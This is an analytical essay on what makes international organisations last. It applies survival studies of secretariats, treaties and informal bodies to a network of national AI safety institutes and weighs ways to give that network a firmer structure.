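Doing technical work did not always protect an organisation during the First World War. In 1902, governments set up a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs. It had nine members when the war started, and its work soon stopped for lack of travel and money. A conference on common technical standards for railways still existed formally, but armies moved their troops by rail, and the rivalry between France and Germany kept it from working. The AI Network is about as small as the drug secretariat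 was, and its subject is becoming as useful to armed forces as railways were in 1914.

In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that external shocks are a leading reason international organisations end. Founders can't prevent shocks such as wars or elections, but some organisations survive them, so design might still affect which ones last.

### Large secretariats and flexible treaties

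Debre and Dijkstra tested this with a sample of 150 organisations. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced by successors, and 9 had become part of another organisation. Debre and Dijkstra counted replaced organisations separately from those that had ended, because the cooperation usually continues under a new name.

Their model estimates an organisation's risk of dying at a given age:

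risk = baseline risk × e^(βx),

where x is 1 if the secretariat has more than 50 staff and 0 if it doesn't. For the years since 1945, they estimated β at −2.22, and e^(−2.22) is about 0.11. An organisation with a large secretariat therefore had about a ninth of the risk of a similar one with a small secretariat. For the whole period since 1815, the figure was about a quarter. If small organisations of some age died at a rate of 2% a year, large ones would die at between 0.2% and 0.5%.

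Only four organisations with large secretariats ceased to exist, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff find compromises between members, look for new tasks and recruit allies when a member turns hostile. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more, and it continued to operate.

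The size of the effect is less certain than the formula suggests. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the others had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. They could therefore have misclassified an obscure defunct organisation with 60 employees, which would make organisations with small secretariats look more likely to fail than they were. They also deliberately included prominent organisations such as the UN and NATO, which are large and still exist. Governments probably give more staff to organisations they already value, and Debre and Dijkstra leave open how much of the effect this explains.

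They had expected flexible organisations to survive better. They checked whether each founding treaty let members withdraw, left the mandate vague, allowed amendments or set an expiry date, and permitted majority voting. Together, these features made no clear difference to survival. Majority voting on its own was associated with a higher risk of death in the early years and a lower one later. Organisations with stronger formal powers, such as a procedure for settling disputes, were less likely to be replaced but not clearly less likely to die.

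War between members and the decline of a dominant power also had no clear effect, which seems to contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. Debre and Dijkstra argue that shocks mostly end organisations with few staff. This fits the large organisations that survived both the world wars and the end of the Cold War, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) still lists 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815.

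### Informal intergovernmental bodies

The AI Network has no treaty or secretariat, so bodies like the G7 may be a closer comparison than the UN. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) collected data on 149 informal intergovernmental organisations, which they define as groups of three or more states that have explicit shared expectations and send high-level representatives to recurring meetings, but have no treaty or permanent secretariat.

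| What had happened to them by 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 63% |
| Added a secretariat | 21 | 14% |
| Added a treaty | 4 | 3% |
| Added both | 11 | 7% |
| Died without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

Only 13% of the informal bodies had died, compared with 34% of formal organisations in an earlier version of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures. But this doesn't show that informal bodies are less likely to die in a given year, because those that were still informal were 19 years old on average, and many formal organisations are much older. If every body had a 1% chance of dying each year, about 17% would be dead after 19 years (1 − 0.99¹⁹) and 45% after 60 years (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

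Vabulas and Snidal mention this problem and add that they are more likely to have found bodies that left records. A group of officials that met twice in 1985 and then lost interest would probably be missing from their data. They also list a renamed or replaced body under its latest name, which leaves some deaths out of the count.

Estimates of how common such bodies are depend on the definition. *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which presents a rival dataset, counts any organisation that governments founded with a non-binding document, and finds that these make up a third of all active international organisations.

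Governments can keep an informal body going for a long time if they want to. The Zangger Committee, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, is more than fifty years old. Security is the main subject of 32% of informal bodies but only 4% of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal think governments choose informal bodies for security because they want to keep their discussions secret and stay free to act as they choose. The same reasons apply to tests of whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack.

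### Why a network can outlive its work

All of these studies leave out bodies like the Network. Those on formal organisations cover only bodies with a secretariat, and Vabulas and Snidal exclude lower-level networks whose members can't make broad political commitments for their states. The G7 lasts partly because heads of government want to attend, whereas the AI institutes send civil servants and scientists, whose ministers may not notice if the Network's meetings stop.

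The end of a network is also harder to detect than the end of a formal organisation. A formal organisation needs offices and annual contributions, so a government that has lost interest has a reason to close it or withdraw. The Network has no common budget, and its members' staff work for their own institutes. Ending it formally would save almost nothing and might annoy a partner, so members who lost interest would probably let it lapse and leave its web page online.

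Researchers usually count a body as dead after ten years without activity. By that rule, the AI institutes would still count as a living network until 2036 even if they had never met again after Seoul in July 2026, and one video call a year would keep them in that category indefinitely. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argues that counting only whether an organisation exists, or formally changes, misses the inertia within it.

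Gray's test is more useful here if trade is replaced with a different measure of output. The Network is alive as a source of guidance on testing, but it looks closer to a zombie as a group that tests models together, because it has reported no joint exercise since July 2025. Another exercise would change that classification at once, as a single meeting did for the Arab Maghreb Union.

### Conditions for a lasting network

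These studies, together with the histories of bank supervisors, navies and nuclear laboratories, suggest seven conditions that could help a network last. None is necessary in every case, and some have much better evidence than others.

Organisations for measurement, post and telecommunications have survived for a long time, so having a recurring task seems to help. However, no study measured how often an organisation's task recurs, and technical work may also last because it is uncontroversial. It also seems to help when every member gains. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations whose members disagreed more were more likely to be replaced. Bank supervisors cooperated best where everyone expected to benefit.

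The evidence on domestic mandates and budgets comes mostly from outside international relations. David Lewis's research on American government agencies, which Debre and Dijkstra cite, found that an agency is more likely to close when its opponents gain power. A network without its own staff is exposed to this risk through each member. Falling national income had no clear effect on organisations' survival, but national income is a poor guide to the budget of one small institute.

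The evidence that a secretariat helps an organisation last is strong for formal organisations and weaker for informal ones, most of which survive without one. The evidence that an international legal basis helps is weak. The histories of the navies and laboratories suggest that it helps to keep technical work apart from politics, but they also show how easily a minister can end technical contact.

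A network with several members that can lead should be better able to survive the loss of its strongest one. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that the exit of a region's dominant country is associated with survival. The remaining members may reform the organisation to win that country back, or dominant countries may tend to leave organisations that can manage without them.

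| Condition | Support | The Network in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring task | Moderate | Met: developers release new models every few months, and members plan guidance on testing agents |
| Gains for every member | Moderate | Mostly met for testing methods, but not for confidential findings about one member's companies |
| Secure domestic mandates and budgets | Moderate, mostly from national agencies | Uneven, and weakest in the United States |
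| Secretariat | Strong for formal organisations, mixed for informal ones | Not met: the British institute coordinates alongside its own work |
| International legal basis | Weak | Not met: there is no treaty or binding agreement |
| Technical work apart from political disputes | Moderate | Partly met: work on methods continued through the quarrels of 2025, but access to new models became political |
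| Several members able to lead | Weak | Met for methods, where Britain, Singapore and Japan have led; not met for access, since most leading developers are American |

The members' mandates differ so much that "uneven" needs some detail. These are the six whose legal position or funding is easiest to compare.

| Member | Legal mandate | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Created and renamed by the Commerce Department; no power over companies | $10 million a year, which Congress must renew; two directors left in 2026 |
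| United Kingdom | A directorate of the science ministry; no power to demand models | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| European Union | The AI Act gives the Commission powers to test models and fine companies | More than 125 staff in the AI Office in 2025, many of them on work other than testing |
| Canada | Part of the industry department | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |
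| South Korea | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run a safety institute | Part of a state research laboratory; pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on synthetic content |
| Australia | Part of the industry department | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 |

The EU's AI Office has the most secure mandate, because removing it would require changing a law that the member states and the European Parliament passed together. Britain has the most money for testing, but a minister could reorganise its institute without asking Parliament. Canada's funding would run out in about 2029 unless the government renews it. The American centre is the most vulnerable, and its absence would harm the other members most.

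### Proposals for a firmer structure

Of the proposals, a permanent secretariat would change the most. A staff of five, at $200,000 each, would cost $1 million a year, about an eightieth of the British institute's budget. That is far below the 50 staff in Debre and Dijkstra's study, so the network should not be expected to be as durable as the World Bank. But five people could keep records, plan the next exercise and remind members of their promises.

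The network's members could take turns to run it. This would spread the work and stop one country from dominating, and the G20 manages with a rotating presidency. With ten members and one-year terms, though, each institute would have the job once a decade and start almost from nothing each time. Kenya had no dedicated institute when it joined and might be unable to take a turn. A government could also refuse its turn, as happened in the Arab Maghreb Union. Members could guard against this by letting the previous host continue if the next one isn't ready.

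Britain already does much of this work as coordinator, so making it the permanent host would be the quickest solution. Its institute has the staff and the testing software that others use. But a British minister could then end the Network's administration by cutting a domestic budget. Other members might also suspect Britain of choosing subjects that suit itself, as they might with any national host.

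The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, would be a more neutral host. It has housed the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, since the task force began in 1989. The task force has no treaty, and its members include countries outside the OECD, such as Singapore and China. A similar arrangement would give the Network experienced administrators without a long negotiation. However, the secretariat would have to follow the OECD's rules on hiring and spending, and its staff could not see classified or confidential test results without new safeguards.

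A UN secretariat would appeal more to countries outside the Network, but those countries, including China and Russia, would probably ask for a say in its work. The American government would probably also object to a UN secretariat. The OECD therefore looks like the better international host for a body that compares tests of mostly American models.

Among the informal bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's table that became partly formal, 21 added a secretariat without a treaty, and only 4 added a treaty without a secretariat. Governments that wanted more structure seem to have valued staff more than legal obligations, or at least found staff easier to agree on.

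Adan and colleagues propose tiers of membership, with associates and observers alongside the core members, which would let the Network grow without bringing everyone into its most sensitive discussions. Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul Statement, would be obvious associates. A larger membership is associated with survival in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, but observers who contribute nothing wouldn't make the Network stronger. The tiers could also cause resentment if the present members kept the top tier for themselves. Published criteria, such as having run models in two joint exercises, would be fairer, though Canada and Kenya would not meet that criterion today.

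Standing working groups may be the most useful change for the least money. One could maintain the guidance, another could test in different languages, and a third could work on agents. Singapore would be a natural leader for the languages group, and Britain for the agents group. If each group met monthly, the work would continue even when a directors' meeting was cancelled, and more members would gain experience of leading. The Network could give each group two years to produce something and close any that didn't, so that inactive groups wouldn't accumulate.

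Joint funding would make a secretariat less dependent on its host, but it matters how much each member pays. If members contributed in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States would supply more than 40% of the budget, and the secretariat could close if that one contributor left. If the ten members paid equal shares of a $1 million budget, each would owe $100,000. That is a trivial sum for the British institute but probably not for the Kenyan one, so richer members might cover the shares of poorer ones. A fund for joint tests would need more money and would raise harder questions, such as who owns the results. The pledges of 2024 avoided these questions because each funder kept control of its own money.

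### The case for staying informal

The Network has moved quickly because it is informal. The institutes held their first meeting six months after leaders announced the idea in Seoul, and they have changed their programme twice since then without seeking parliamentary approval. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, list speed, flexibility, ambiguity and weaker enforcement among the reasons governments choose such bodies. A treaty on how to test AI agents would probably be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

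A hostile government would also find little to abolish, because the Network has no headquarters or membership fees. The American institute could skip two joint exercises and then host a meeting without anyone having to negotiate its return. A formal organisation might have forced the US government to choose between paying and leaving in early 2025, and it could easily have left.

Still, a government looking for bodies to leave may choose informal ones too. In January 2026, the White House ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Most were formal, but the list included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments without a treaty. The AI institutes' Network was not on the list, perhaps because American officials thought it served their interests. If they changed their minds, they could stop attending without an announcement, and the Network has no permanent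 staff to persuade them to come back or to find a replacement.

A small secretariat at the OECD would keep most of the network's speed, because members could still change their programme by agreement among themselves. It would be a modest target for a hostile government, but it would also employ a few people to keep the other members working. Until members agree to create one, they could set the dates and hosts of meetings two years ahead. This would cost almost nothing and would help because partners who expect a network to end have less reason to cooperate while it lasts.
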